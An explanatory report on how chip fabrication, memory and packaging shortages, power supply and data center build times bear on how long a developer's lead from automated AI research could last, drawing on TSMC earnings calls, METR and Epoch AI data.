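# Does the supply of chips, power and data centers limit how long a lead from automated AI research lasts?

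## What is a lead in automated AI research, and where does compute come in?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do most or all of the work of improving AI, from choosing experiments to writing and testing code. The companies that build the strongest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now give a growing part of that work to their models. Better models are also better at research, so the developer that automates the most may gain a lead, meaning that its models begin to improve much faster than its competitors' models. How long the lead would last depends partly on hardware. AI models run on specialized chips in large data centers, and a new chip factory takes years to build, while software can improve in weeks. The leader could therefore make a lot of progress before it or its competitors got many more chips.

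### Compute and software

AI progress comes from more compute and from software progress. Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they provide. Software progress means any gain in performance that does not come from more or better chips, including gains from better algorithms, data, training methods and tools. Each can partly substitute for the other. For example, a new method that trains an equally good model with half the calculation is as useful for that purpose as doubling the number of chips.

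AI software can improve much faster than the hardware it runs on. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, point out that a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. They therefore focus on a case where software progress keeps speeding up while the supply of chips stays fixed. They call this a software-driven intelligence explosion; a plainer name is software-only acceleration.

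A developer's compute stock is the amount of compute it can use at a given moment, and three kinds of work compete for it. Experiment compute tests ideas, such as by training one small model with a proposed change and another without it. Training compute goes into the final training of a model for release, which can take three months or more. Inference compute runs finished models. Until recently inference mostly meant answering customers, but automated researchers run on it too, and an agent debugging code overnight occupies chips that could have run an experiment or served a paying user. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's use of AI agents in mid-August at more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and use at the 90th percentile at more than $7,000.

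Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate covers only the researchers, who would also need chips from the same stock to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that researchers need chips to tell their good ideas from their bad ones, and that chips have no useful experiments to run without researchers.

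A company can redirect its chips within days, as OpenAI did, though adding to the stock takes years. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI confined research on its Astra model to higher-security environments. Over the following week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and an increase in chips allotted to other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI thinks its researchers found other uses for the chips.

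### How much of the research AI already does

Automation has reached the stages of AI research unevenly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and gathering the data), running them, and analyzing the results. AI has advanced furthest in writing code. Chan and colleagues note that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

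According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the first figure counts lines of code merged into the company's main codebase that its records attribute to its model, Claude. Lines of code are a crude measure of productivity. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 26% comes from a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, on which Claude can "lead" a piece of work without doing it fully autonomously. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported that Claude had some part in more than 90% of the research but worked fully autonomously in none of the areas Anthropic measured.

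People still make most of the choices in AI research. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the session up to that point and asked it for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared that suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 64% of the time with the best model of April 2026, up from 51% with the best model of November 2025. Because the researcher had chosen badly in every case, these results don't show that the models choose as well as researchers overall. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models did better only about 20% of the time. OpenAI's data also suggest that agents still need people. Over the half-year to July, more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed at least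 one human intervention. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

At the end of 2026, AI research is only partly automated, but the automation is already large enough to affect the pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

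Tadepalli disputes that last number. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had every reason to give them proportionally more compute to test their extra ideas. If that extra compute is counted as a separate cause, AI's share falls below half. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's point concerns all the compute used for research. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. If Tadepalli is right, a good part of today's acceleration would disappear without a continuing supply of new chips. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against an early limit, but by Tadepalli's account Anthropic was adding research compute all the while.

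### Calendar lag and capability gap

People use "lead" for two different quantities. Calendar lag is how many months later a rival reaches a level the leader has already reached. The capability gap is how far apart the two are at one moment, which can be measured in years of progress at the pace before automation. While everyone moves at that pace, a six-month lag is also a gap of half a year, but once progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger gap.

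Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. The leader's research speeds up to twice its old pace at month 0 and four times its old pace at month 12, so the rival's speeds up at months 6 and 18. The levels in the table are years of progress at the old pace, counted from where the rival stood at month 0.

| Month | Leader's level | Rival's level | Calendar lag | Capability gap |
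|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 months | 0.5 years |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 12 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 18 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 6 months | 2 years |

The gap has quadrupled, although the rival is still the same number of months behind. The lag can also shrink while the gap stays the same. A gap equal to one year of progress at the old pace takes twelve months to cross at that pace, but three months at four times that pace.

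Whether the lag or the gap matters depends on the use. A business that only needs a model as good as today's best cares about the lag, because that is how long it waits for a second supplier. In a direct contest, such as attack and defense in computer networks, the gap matters because both sides use what they have at the time. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, which means a widening gap. They also say that the spread of capabilities to others can counteract this, which it does by shortening the lag.

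Measuring a gap in years of earlier progress has a precedent. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as roughly two years of past progress in the last year. The result depends, however, on how the conversion is done. The analysis *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* covers a jump of about eight points on a capability index between two Claude models released two months apart, in February and April 2026. That jump equals about six months of earlier progress if measured in points, but 8.6 months if measured by Anthropic's own estimate of the change in growth rate. The result also depends on which earlier period is the baseline. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.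 A year of progress at the 2025 pace is therefore worth nearly two at the 2023 pace.

The size of a lead also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays the point that the companies have unreleased models stronger than their public ones, and that the acceleration is clear only when those models are included. A rival that has matched the leader's best public model may still be well behind the models the leader's own researchers use.

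### Two opposite effects of slow hardware

If two developers have 100,000 chips each and the leader's software improves to get four times as much out of every chip, the rival would need 400,000 chips to match it with hardware alone. In an ordinary market a rich rival might buy the other 300,000, but it cannot if new chips take years to arrive. In that case the leader cannot add chips either, so all its further progress must come from the 100,000 it has. The build time, from decision or order to working hardware, limits both developers, and its effect on the lead depends on which one it slows more.

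Slow hardware could cap the leader. Automated researchers would keep finding improvements until the easy ones ran out, or until testing the next idea took more compute than the leader could spare. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, takes the prospect of runaway software progress seriously, but he told Transformer in 2025 that limited compute was "the strongest objection" to it (*When AI starts writing itself*). Anthropic likewise expects that if AI systems came to build their own successors, the pace would depend entirely on the compute available and on how quickly they found ways to use it more efficiently. In the table's example, suppose the leader hits its limit at month 18 and stops at 4.5. The rival, by now moving at four times the old pace, reaches the same point at month 24. The calendar lag stayed at six months throughout, but the gap shrank from two years to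 nothing.

The cap shortens a lead in this way only if three conditions hold. First, software progress on a fixed stock of chips must stall, or nearly stall, well before much new hardware arrives. Second, the rival must be able to reach the same limit. It needs a comparable stock of chips, since with half as many it would probably stall at a lower level, and it needs either automated researchers about as good as the leader's or a way to copy the leader's results. Third, the leader must not have used its months ahead to secure a lasting advantage, such as a claim on the next chips produced.

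The other possibility is that slow hardware growth keeps the present division of chips in place. A developer behind in software would normally try to catch up by buying more computing power, but long build times prevent that. This lengthens the lead only if the leader starts with at least as many chips as its rivals. If a rival has more, the delay protects the rival. There must also be little spare capacity for sale or rent, and new capacity must not go mainly to rivals. The leader's software must have plenty of room to improve, or its progress will hit the cap. Copying must be slow or poor enough that rivals can't use it to make up for the hardware they can't buy.

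Even with a fixed total of chips, a rival with many customers could in principle move chips from them to its own researchers, though it would lose revenue. The episode at OpenAI showed how fast a company can move chips from one kind of research to another, and this shift could be larger. The freeze holds only if the rival is unwilling to lose that much revenue, or if the chips gained this way are too few to matter.

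Both effects could occur in turn. In the first months, the shortage would keep rivals from getting more hardware while the leader's software was still improving quickly. Later the leader would reach its own limit and its software would stop improving, and rivals would start to catch up using the chips they already had. The lead would last about as long as the leader's software kept improving, plus the time rivals needed to make the same improvements, unless enough new hardware arrived first to ease the shortage for everyone.

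## How long does it take to make more AI chips?

How fast a developer can add computing power depends on where the extra chips come from. If a production line has room, an order becomes a working server in about six months. If a chip factory (a "fab") has floor space but too few machines, its owner has to order and install more, which usually takes over a year. If the floor space is full too, someone has to build a new fab, and large numbers of chips arrive three to five years after the decision. At the end of 2026 the lines are full, so a developer that wants many more chips than it has already ordered must wait for new capacity or get chips that would have gone to someone else.

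### From order to working server

Nvidia, Google and other companies design AI chips but hire a manufacturer, called a foundry, to make them. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. Each generation of its manufacturing methods has a name such as 5-nanometer or 3-nanometer, and a smaller number means a newer method that fits more circuits into the same area. Most current AI chips use the 3-nanometer generation or the one before it.

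A finished processor is useless without fast memory beside it, so an AI chip needs parts from several factories. These are rough times for each step when the line has room:

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer production | The foundry builds the processors on wafers | 3–4 months |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers produce fast memory chips and stack them, while the foundry works on the wafers | About 6 months |
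| Advanced packaging | The foundry or a contractor joins processors and memory stacks on one base | 1–2 months |
| Server assembly | A manufacturer builds the chips into servers and tests them | A few weeks |

Together the steps take five to seven months if the memory was ordered early enough. A shortage at one step delays every later step, so extra processors don't give a developer more compute until it has memory stacks to go with them.

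In 2026, customers waited in the queue for longer than it takes to make the chips. Tsai (2026), in *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year*, reported in June that the wait for 3-nanometer production had grown to more than twelve months. With that wait, a rival that ordered more chips as soon as it saw the leader pull ahead would not receive them for more than a year.

Packaging capacity also limits the supply of AI chips. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that it was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. When an analyst asked about a competing packaging method, Wei welcomed it. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, and it sells more of them if other companies can package what it cannot. TSMC is also building one of the world's largest packaging bases in Chiayi county (Qin and Yang, *TSMC Expands Advanced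 Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, 2026). Packaging plants need less elaborate machines than fabs do, so the packaging shortage will probably ease before the wafer shortage.

The memory shortage also affects products outside AI. In June, Wei told reporters that PC makers might cut the memory in their machines to cope (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By July, chipmakers were urging the White House not to intervene broadly in the memory market (Deutscher, 2026, *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*). On the July call, Wei joked that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with about 68% at TSMC. A margin that high suggests memory buyers have few alternatives.

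Making more high-bandwidth memory can leave fewer foundry wafers for the processors that use it. Each memory stack sits on a chip called a base die, and TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists these base dies among the products that use its 3-nanometer lines.

### More tools in an existing fab

A fab's output depends on its tools, the machines that print, deposit and etch the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research make many of the other tools.

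TSMC's second fab in Arizona suggests how long it takes to equip a finished building and start production. Construction was complete by April 2026. In July, Chen (2026) wrote in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the tools would move in during the fourth quarter. By October, installation was under way and TSMC was aiming to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of its latest call with investors. That is roughly nine months from the arrival of the tools to planned production, on top of the time the toolmakers need to build them.

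TSMC can add capacity more quickly, within months, by reusing tools and space it already has. It is converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer work in Tainan, Taiwan, and moving orders between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines. It also plans to wind down two old fabs that use smaller wafers, which will free space for advanced production. These measures cannot go on for long, because a converted tool no longer makes 5-nanometer chips, which customers are also queuing for, and closing an old fab frees its space only once.

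TSMC also needs new tools, and its statements about them changed during the year. In April Wei was "very happy" with the toolmakers' support. In June he said that machines for advanced chips were in short supply, and that the toolmakers blamed a lack of components from their own suppliers. In July the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, foresaw no bottleneck to the company's expansion plans. On December 4, at the groundbreaking of a fifth Arizona fab, Wei told customers that there were no spare wafers left for them. According to 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026), he then pointed out executives of ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience and suggested that customers complain to them. Edser's *They did not give us enough tools* (2026) quotes his explanation in its title.

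Wei was joking, and TSMC has a motive to blame its suppliers when its customers are impatient. The toolmakers could also reply that TSMC's plans grew during the year. The company raised its 2026 capital budget by about 15% in July and announced another Tainan fab in October. A toolmaker that had prepared for the earlier plans could not deliver extra machines immediately. That may also explain why Huang saw no bottleneck in July, since TSMC arranges tools well in advance and its plans then grew again.

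Other evidence points to a shortage of chipmaking tools. In October, ASML expected demand for its machines to exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028, and customers were already trying to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). ASML is expanding, but the increase an analyst mentioned on TSMC's July call was for 2028. Also in October, TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*). This is what we would expect if TSMC could not get more tools that year by spending more, though it may simply have kept to a budget it had already raised in July.

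A tool shortage affects new fabs as well as existing ones. If toolmakers cannot supply the fabs already under construction, starting more will not add any chips before about 2029.

### A new fab

In April, Wei said that, as a rule of thumb, a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to "ramp it up", meaning to raise output to the planned level. As TSMC's chief executive, he has an interest in saying this, since he was answering a question about a would-be competitor, Elon Musk's Terafab project. But his construction time is consistent with independent figures. John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 584 days from the start of construction to the start of production in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in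 the United States. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

Those averages cover simple fabs as well as advanced ones, and they stop when production starts, before the ramp. TSMC's own recent projects show how long an advanced fab takes and how far its schedule can move:

| Fab | Start | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | Announced 2020 | Late 2024 |
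| Arizona, second | Under construction by December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (plan) |
| Arizona, third | Groundbreaking in spring 2025 | After tools arrive in September 2027 (plan) |
| Tainan, 3-nanometer | Announced April 2026 | First half of 2027 (plan) |
| Tainan, another 3-nanometer | Announced October 2026 | First half of 2028 (plan) |

The first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production. Its yields (the share of chips that work) are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. In December 2022, TSMC planned to start production at the second fab in 2026 (TSMC, 2022), but the date later slipped to 2028. In January 2026 the company moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed for chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's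 Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Since October, TSMC has aimed for the third quarter of that year. Strong demand therefore sped up the project by perhaps a year, but it will still have taken more than four and a half years.

TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab (Evertiq, *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab*, 2025) about 29 months before the date set for moving in tools. If getting from there to production takes as long as in the second fab, production will start in mid-2028, a little over three years after the groundbreaking. TSMC has learned to build faster in Arizona, but the total time is still within Wei's range.

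The time from announcement to production is much shorter in Tainan. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports that TSMC decided in October to add a 3-nanometer fab there, with production in the first half of 2028, fifteen to twenty months after the announcement. For the earlier Tainan fab, which TSMC announced in April 2026, the interval is only nine to fourteen months. Nobody builds a fab from nothing in that time, so TSMC must have started work on the site, or had a building it could use, before it told investors. The same is probably true of the newer fab. These intervals measure how long outsiders wait for production after an announcement, which can be much shorter than the build time.

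A new generation of chipmaking takes even longer. Wei estimated that it takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, the successor to 2-nanometer, build capacity for it and ramp up production. A14 should enter volume production in 2028, so TSMC chose it well before the current rush. Even once a process is ready, its output takes time to grow. The 2-nanometer generation entered volume production at the end of 2025 and accounted for only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

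TSMC's caution adds to the delay. The company would be left paying for idle fabs if demand for AI faded, so it does not build everything that customers ask for. Wei said in July that every customer's forecast was honest but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because several companies each expect to win the same business. TSMC also checks the progress of its customers' data centers to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. A leader whose software suddenly began to improve much faster would have to convince TSMC that its need for chips was real before construction began.

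### Why compute has grown so fast all the same

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has doubled about every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, compute would grow more than a hundredfold in the four or so years that the first Arizona fab took.

A long build time delays the response to new demand without limiting how much capacity arrives each month. The fabs that open in 2027 result from decisions made between 2022 and 2026, and many projects run at the same time. TSMC has nearly 25 projects under way around the world. It spent $101 billion on equipment and buildings in the three years to 2025 and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. In October, analysts expected it to spend between $75 billion and $90 billion in 2027, according to 张. New capacity will therefore keep arriving through the rest of the decade, whatever happens to AI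 software.

New fabs alone can't account for the growth, however. TSMC expects its revenue to rise by 44% in 2026, but part of that comes from higher prices and costlier products. Its physical output is therefore growing by less than 44%, while compute is growing 3.3-fold. The rest of the growth comes from shifting production from other products to AI chips, and from chips that do more calculation per wafer.

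TSMC's revenue allows a rough split of the yearly factor of 3.3 between higher spending on manufacturing and better chips. High-performance computing, the category that contains AI chips, rose from 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 66% in the second, while phone chips fell from 26% to 22%. Revenue from high-performance computing grew by 20% in each of the two quarters, a pace that would double it in about a year. If AI chips have kept the same pace, higher spending would account for a factor of 2.1 a year and better chips for the remaining 1.6. The split is rough because the category also covers ordinary processors, whose share may be shrinking, and because revenue is only a proxy for the number of wafers made.

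Foundries contribute fairly little to the gain from better chips. TSMC says its A14 process will be 10–15% faster than its 2-nanometer process at the same power and fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area, and such a step comes every few years. Most of the improvement has to come from chip design, such as circuits that calculate with fewer digits, which is accurate enough for much AI work. Design improvements also take years to prepare because they require a new chip generation, but they don't require a new building.

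### How much capacity is left to shift

The fastest way to make more AI chips is to switch production from phone and car chips, but this can be done only once. In the second quarter of 2026, everything outside high-performance computing brought in 34% of TSMC's revenue. If TSMC switched all of that production to AI chips at the same revenue per wafer, its production for high-performance computing would rise by about half. At a doubling every seven months, that is about four months of growth. Switching only the phone chips would add about three months of growth.

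Even this overstates how much capacity TSMC could shift, because some of the other 34% comes from old lines that cannot make advanced chips, and the phone makers are large customers that TSMC does not want to lose. The company says it does not "play favorites". Shifting capacity has also contributed less to recent growth than the change in shares suggests. Between the first and second quarters, revenue from high-performance computing rose by about $4.6 billion, while revenue from phone chips fell by about $0.5 billion. So at most about a tenth of the increase came from capacity shifted away from phones, and some of the fall in phone revenue was probably the usual dip in phone sales early in the year. TSMC got the rest by adding output, running its existing tools faster and raising prices.

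Shifts that don't show up in TSMC's categories may be larger. A customer can move its own wafers from ordinary processors to AI chips, for example, without changing those categories. But demand for ordinary processors is also rising, because AI agents run other programs on them, so this source of extra AI chips may be running out. In July, Wei described working with customers to balance the two kinds of chip.

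Once the shifting is over, AI compute can grow only as fast as total output and chip quality together. If output grows by at most TSMC's 44% a year and better chips still contribute a factor of 1.6, the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of at most about 2.3 a year, doubling roughly every ten months instead of every seven. More shortages of memory or tools would slow growth further, while the fabs opening in 2027 and 2028 could speed it up.

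A ten-month doubling time is still fast. At that rate, the world's compute would grow by about a quarter in three months and about fivefold in two years. Software-only acceleration is therefore a fair description of only the first few months after a breakthrough, while the stock of chips is close to fixed.

Whether a rival can catch up through hardware depends on its share of that growth. In the example of the two developers with 100,000 chips each, the rival needed 400,000 to match a leader whose software had become four times as efficient. If both developers' stocks grew at the world's rate, the rival would have 400,000 chips, or the equivalent in better ones, after about 20 months, but so would the leader, who would be just as far ahead. To catch up, the rival has to expand its stock faster than the world does, and while there is no spare capacity, every extra chip it gets leaves one fewer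 for other buyers.

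## How long does it take to house and power the chips?

A developer that orders more chips also needs a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. On a new site where power is already available, the first chips can start running about sixteen months after the ground is cleared, and a site that draws about a gigawatt takes two to three years. The fastest builder has done both in roughly half the time. A campus that has to wait for a utility to build power stations can take four or five years.

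A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures their size by IT power, the electricity the computing hardware needs. Cooling and other equipment add 20–50% to that. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the peak calculation speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. The numbers are estimates, and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts about 80% of the IT power figures within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

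### Site, power and construction

Developers choose sites mainly for their power supply. Distance from users matters little because a signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about a twentieth of a second, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a long answer, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Texas attracts many projects because it has plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory hurdles.

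The time to bring power to a site depends on what is already there:

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Substation, built by the local utility | 12–18 months |
| On-site gas plant of a few hundred megawatts | About a year of construction |
| Large power plant | 2–6 years |
| Solar, wind or battery project | About 5 years |
| Long-distance transmission line | About 10 years |
| Data center building, from cleared land to running chips | 16 months to 3 years |

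*These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* gives the times for renewable projects and transmission lines. It also describes a backlog of gas turbine orders stretching into the early 2030s. AEP Ohio, the utility for much of the Columbus area, had to pause new data center connections.

Many developers therefore build their own gas plants. Cleanview, which tracks data centers' power supplies through permits and satellite images, found that a 360 MW plant at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took thirteen months to build, not counting any time the developer spent waiting for turbines. In the first half of 2026, the largest new proposals still relied entirely on off-grid power, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026).

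Diesel generators cannot fill the gap for long, because American air-quality rules impose heavy permitting requirements on a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and a gigawatt of diesel generators could exceed that threshold within hours.

A shortage of electrical equipment may outlast the current rush. Besides turbines, a large site needs transformers, which change the voltage of the incoming power, and switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. The commentary *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that new factories for this equipment pay off only if AI demand lasts ten to thirty years. Equipment makers therefore have the same reason for caution as TSMC.

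Construction can overlap with work on the power supply. Builders put up a large campus in phases, so the first building can run while others are still under construction. Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof is finished to complete the interior, install the server racks and network, and get the chips running.

### What the fast sites had in common

Five sites show how much build times vary. The months in this table run from the first work on the ground.

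| Site | Work began | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee (xAI) | April 2024 | 139 MW after 4 months | 340 MW after 15 months |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 16 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | 1,037 MW after 32 months |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |
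| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | December 2024 | 1,117 MW after 48 months (plan) | 2,064 MW after 60 months (plan) |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, built the two fastest. In xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company says that it finished Colossus 1 in 122 days after others had told it to expect 24 months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives a similar figure, 131 days from the first work to 100,000 H100 chips. But xAI did not start from an empty field. It refitted a former Electrolux factory, so the walls and roof were already there.

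xAI also worked around the local grid, which could not supply enough power. Cleanview reports that aerial photographs showed up to 35 gas turbines on the site, which had a permit for 15. xAI removed many of them once 300 MW of grid power was available. According to an article on the Memphis sites, *The Factory That Changed Everything*, the company built its own substation in 97 days instead of waiting 12 to 18 months for the utility.

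Colossus 2 used similar methods on a larger scale. In July 2025 xAI bought a former power plant a few miles away in Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for a year without a permit (Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*). The state approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, eight months after the purchase, when the site had already been running on temporary turbines for about five months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have put the turbines across the state line to get faster approval.

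New Carlisle and Abilene are better guides to how long an ordinary large project takes. Both had their first buildings running sixteen months after land clearing began. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that the site already had a 200 MW substation from 2022 to power the first two buildings, while the larger 1 GW substation was still unfinished. Company announcements can make such projects look faster. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at New Carlisle started in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running seven months later, but Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates land clearing there to February 2024.

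At Meta's Hyperion campus, the buildings will be ready long before the power. By September 2026, three of the nine buildings were complete and three more had finished or nearly finished roofs, but no chips were running. In *Meta Hyperion*, Epoch AI expects the chips to start running at the end of 2028, when the utility, Entergy Louisiana, plans to finish two gas plants next to the campus. A third plant should follow in 2029. The expected start has slipped by almost a year since November 2025, when Epoch expected the first phase in January 2028. Meta has also raised its planned capacity for the campus from 2 GW to 5 GW, as Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Meta Expands Louisiana Data Center Campus To 5GW*.

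To build faster at Prometheus, its site in Ohio, Meta housed chips in large weatherproof tents. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reports that the tents halved the build time, since Meta's earlier buildings there took two to three years. But the tents then had to wait for power. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* records cooling or power equipment beside the first five in January 2026, but evidence that four of them were running came only at the end of August, when part of the gas plant next door was operating. The last six tents had also been put up by then, but the plant meant to power them is not due until the third quarter of 2028.

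A developer can save perhaps a year on the building, but this helps only if the developer also has power. xAI got both early by taking over an old factory and an old power plant, but the number of such sites is limited.

### Local opposition

Residents and local governments can block a site or make it less attractive. One of the seven American sites of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, is in Lordstown, Ohio, which has banned future data centers. Another, in Saline Township, Michigan, also faces local opposition (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, 2026). In Memphis, environmental and civil rights groups took legal action over xAI's turbines, and residents blamed the emissions for poor air. xAI then added generation in Mississippi, so the opposition changed where the turbines went but did not stop xAI's Colossus 2 data center from growing.

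Opposition probably hurts developers without a site more than those that have one. A ban on future data centers, like the one in Lordstown, leaves existing projects in place. If more towns pass such bans, companies that already hold land and permits will have an advantage over rivals that try to expand later.

### Epoch's forecast of a slowdown

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the wait for it. Small amounts can be rented at once, but larger ones require the developer to build things:

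| Investment in compute | Main task | Estimated build time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Expand a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced factory | 4–5 years |

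The wait grows by four to five years as spending rises from $30 million to $300 billion. That is four tenfold steps, which gives the estimate of a year per step. Epoch also assumed that investors would not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They would fund one round and see what it earned before deciding on the next, so longer build times would also delay each decision.

OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion at the time, and its stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030. With the delays Epoch estimated, it would get there around 2035. The forecast covered a developer's whole stock of compute, and Epoch thought that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share. Epoch also thought the delay might be as short as four months per tenfold increase.

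The table's build times have been fairly accurate. Abilene cost about $31 billion and took 29 months, which fits the table. Colossus 2 reached a slightly higher cost in 16 months, much faster than the table's estimate.

Schedules have slipped, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast in November 2025 when several sites would reach 1 GW of total power, including cooling. Total power here is IT power plus Epoch's usual allowance of 20% for Amazon and 40% for the others. On this measure, New Carlisle reached 1 GW in March 2026, about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were about four months late. Prometheus was due in May and was still just short of 1 GW in late November.

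The slowdown did not arrive in 2026. The rough calculation from TSMC's revenue put growth in spending on AI chips at about 2.1-fold a year, close to OpenAI's earlier rate. The largest sites have also grown faster than before. Epoch AI finds that the most compute at any one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute of the leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025.

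Epoch's assumption about investors seems to be the one that failed. Companies did not wait for one round of investment to pay off before starting the next. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, in June 2026 the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. When projects overlap like this, long build times need not slow growth.

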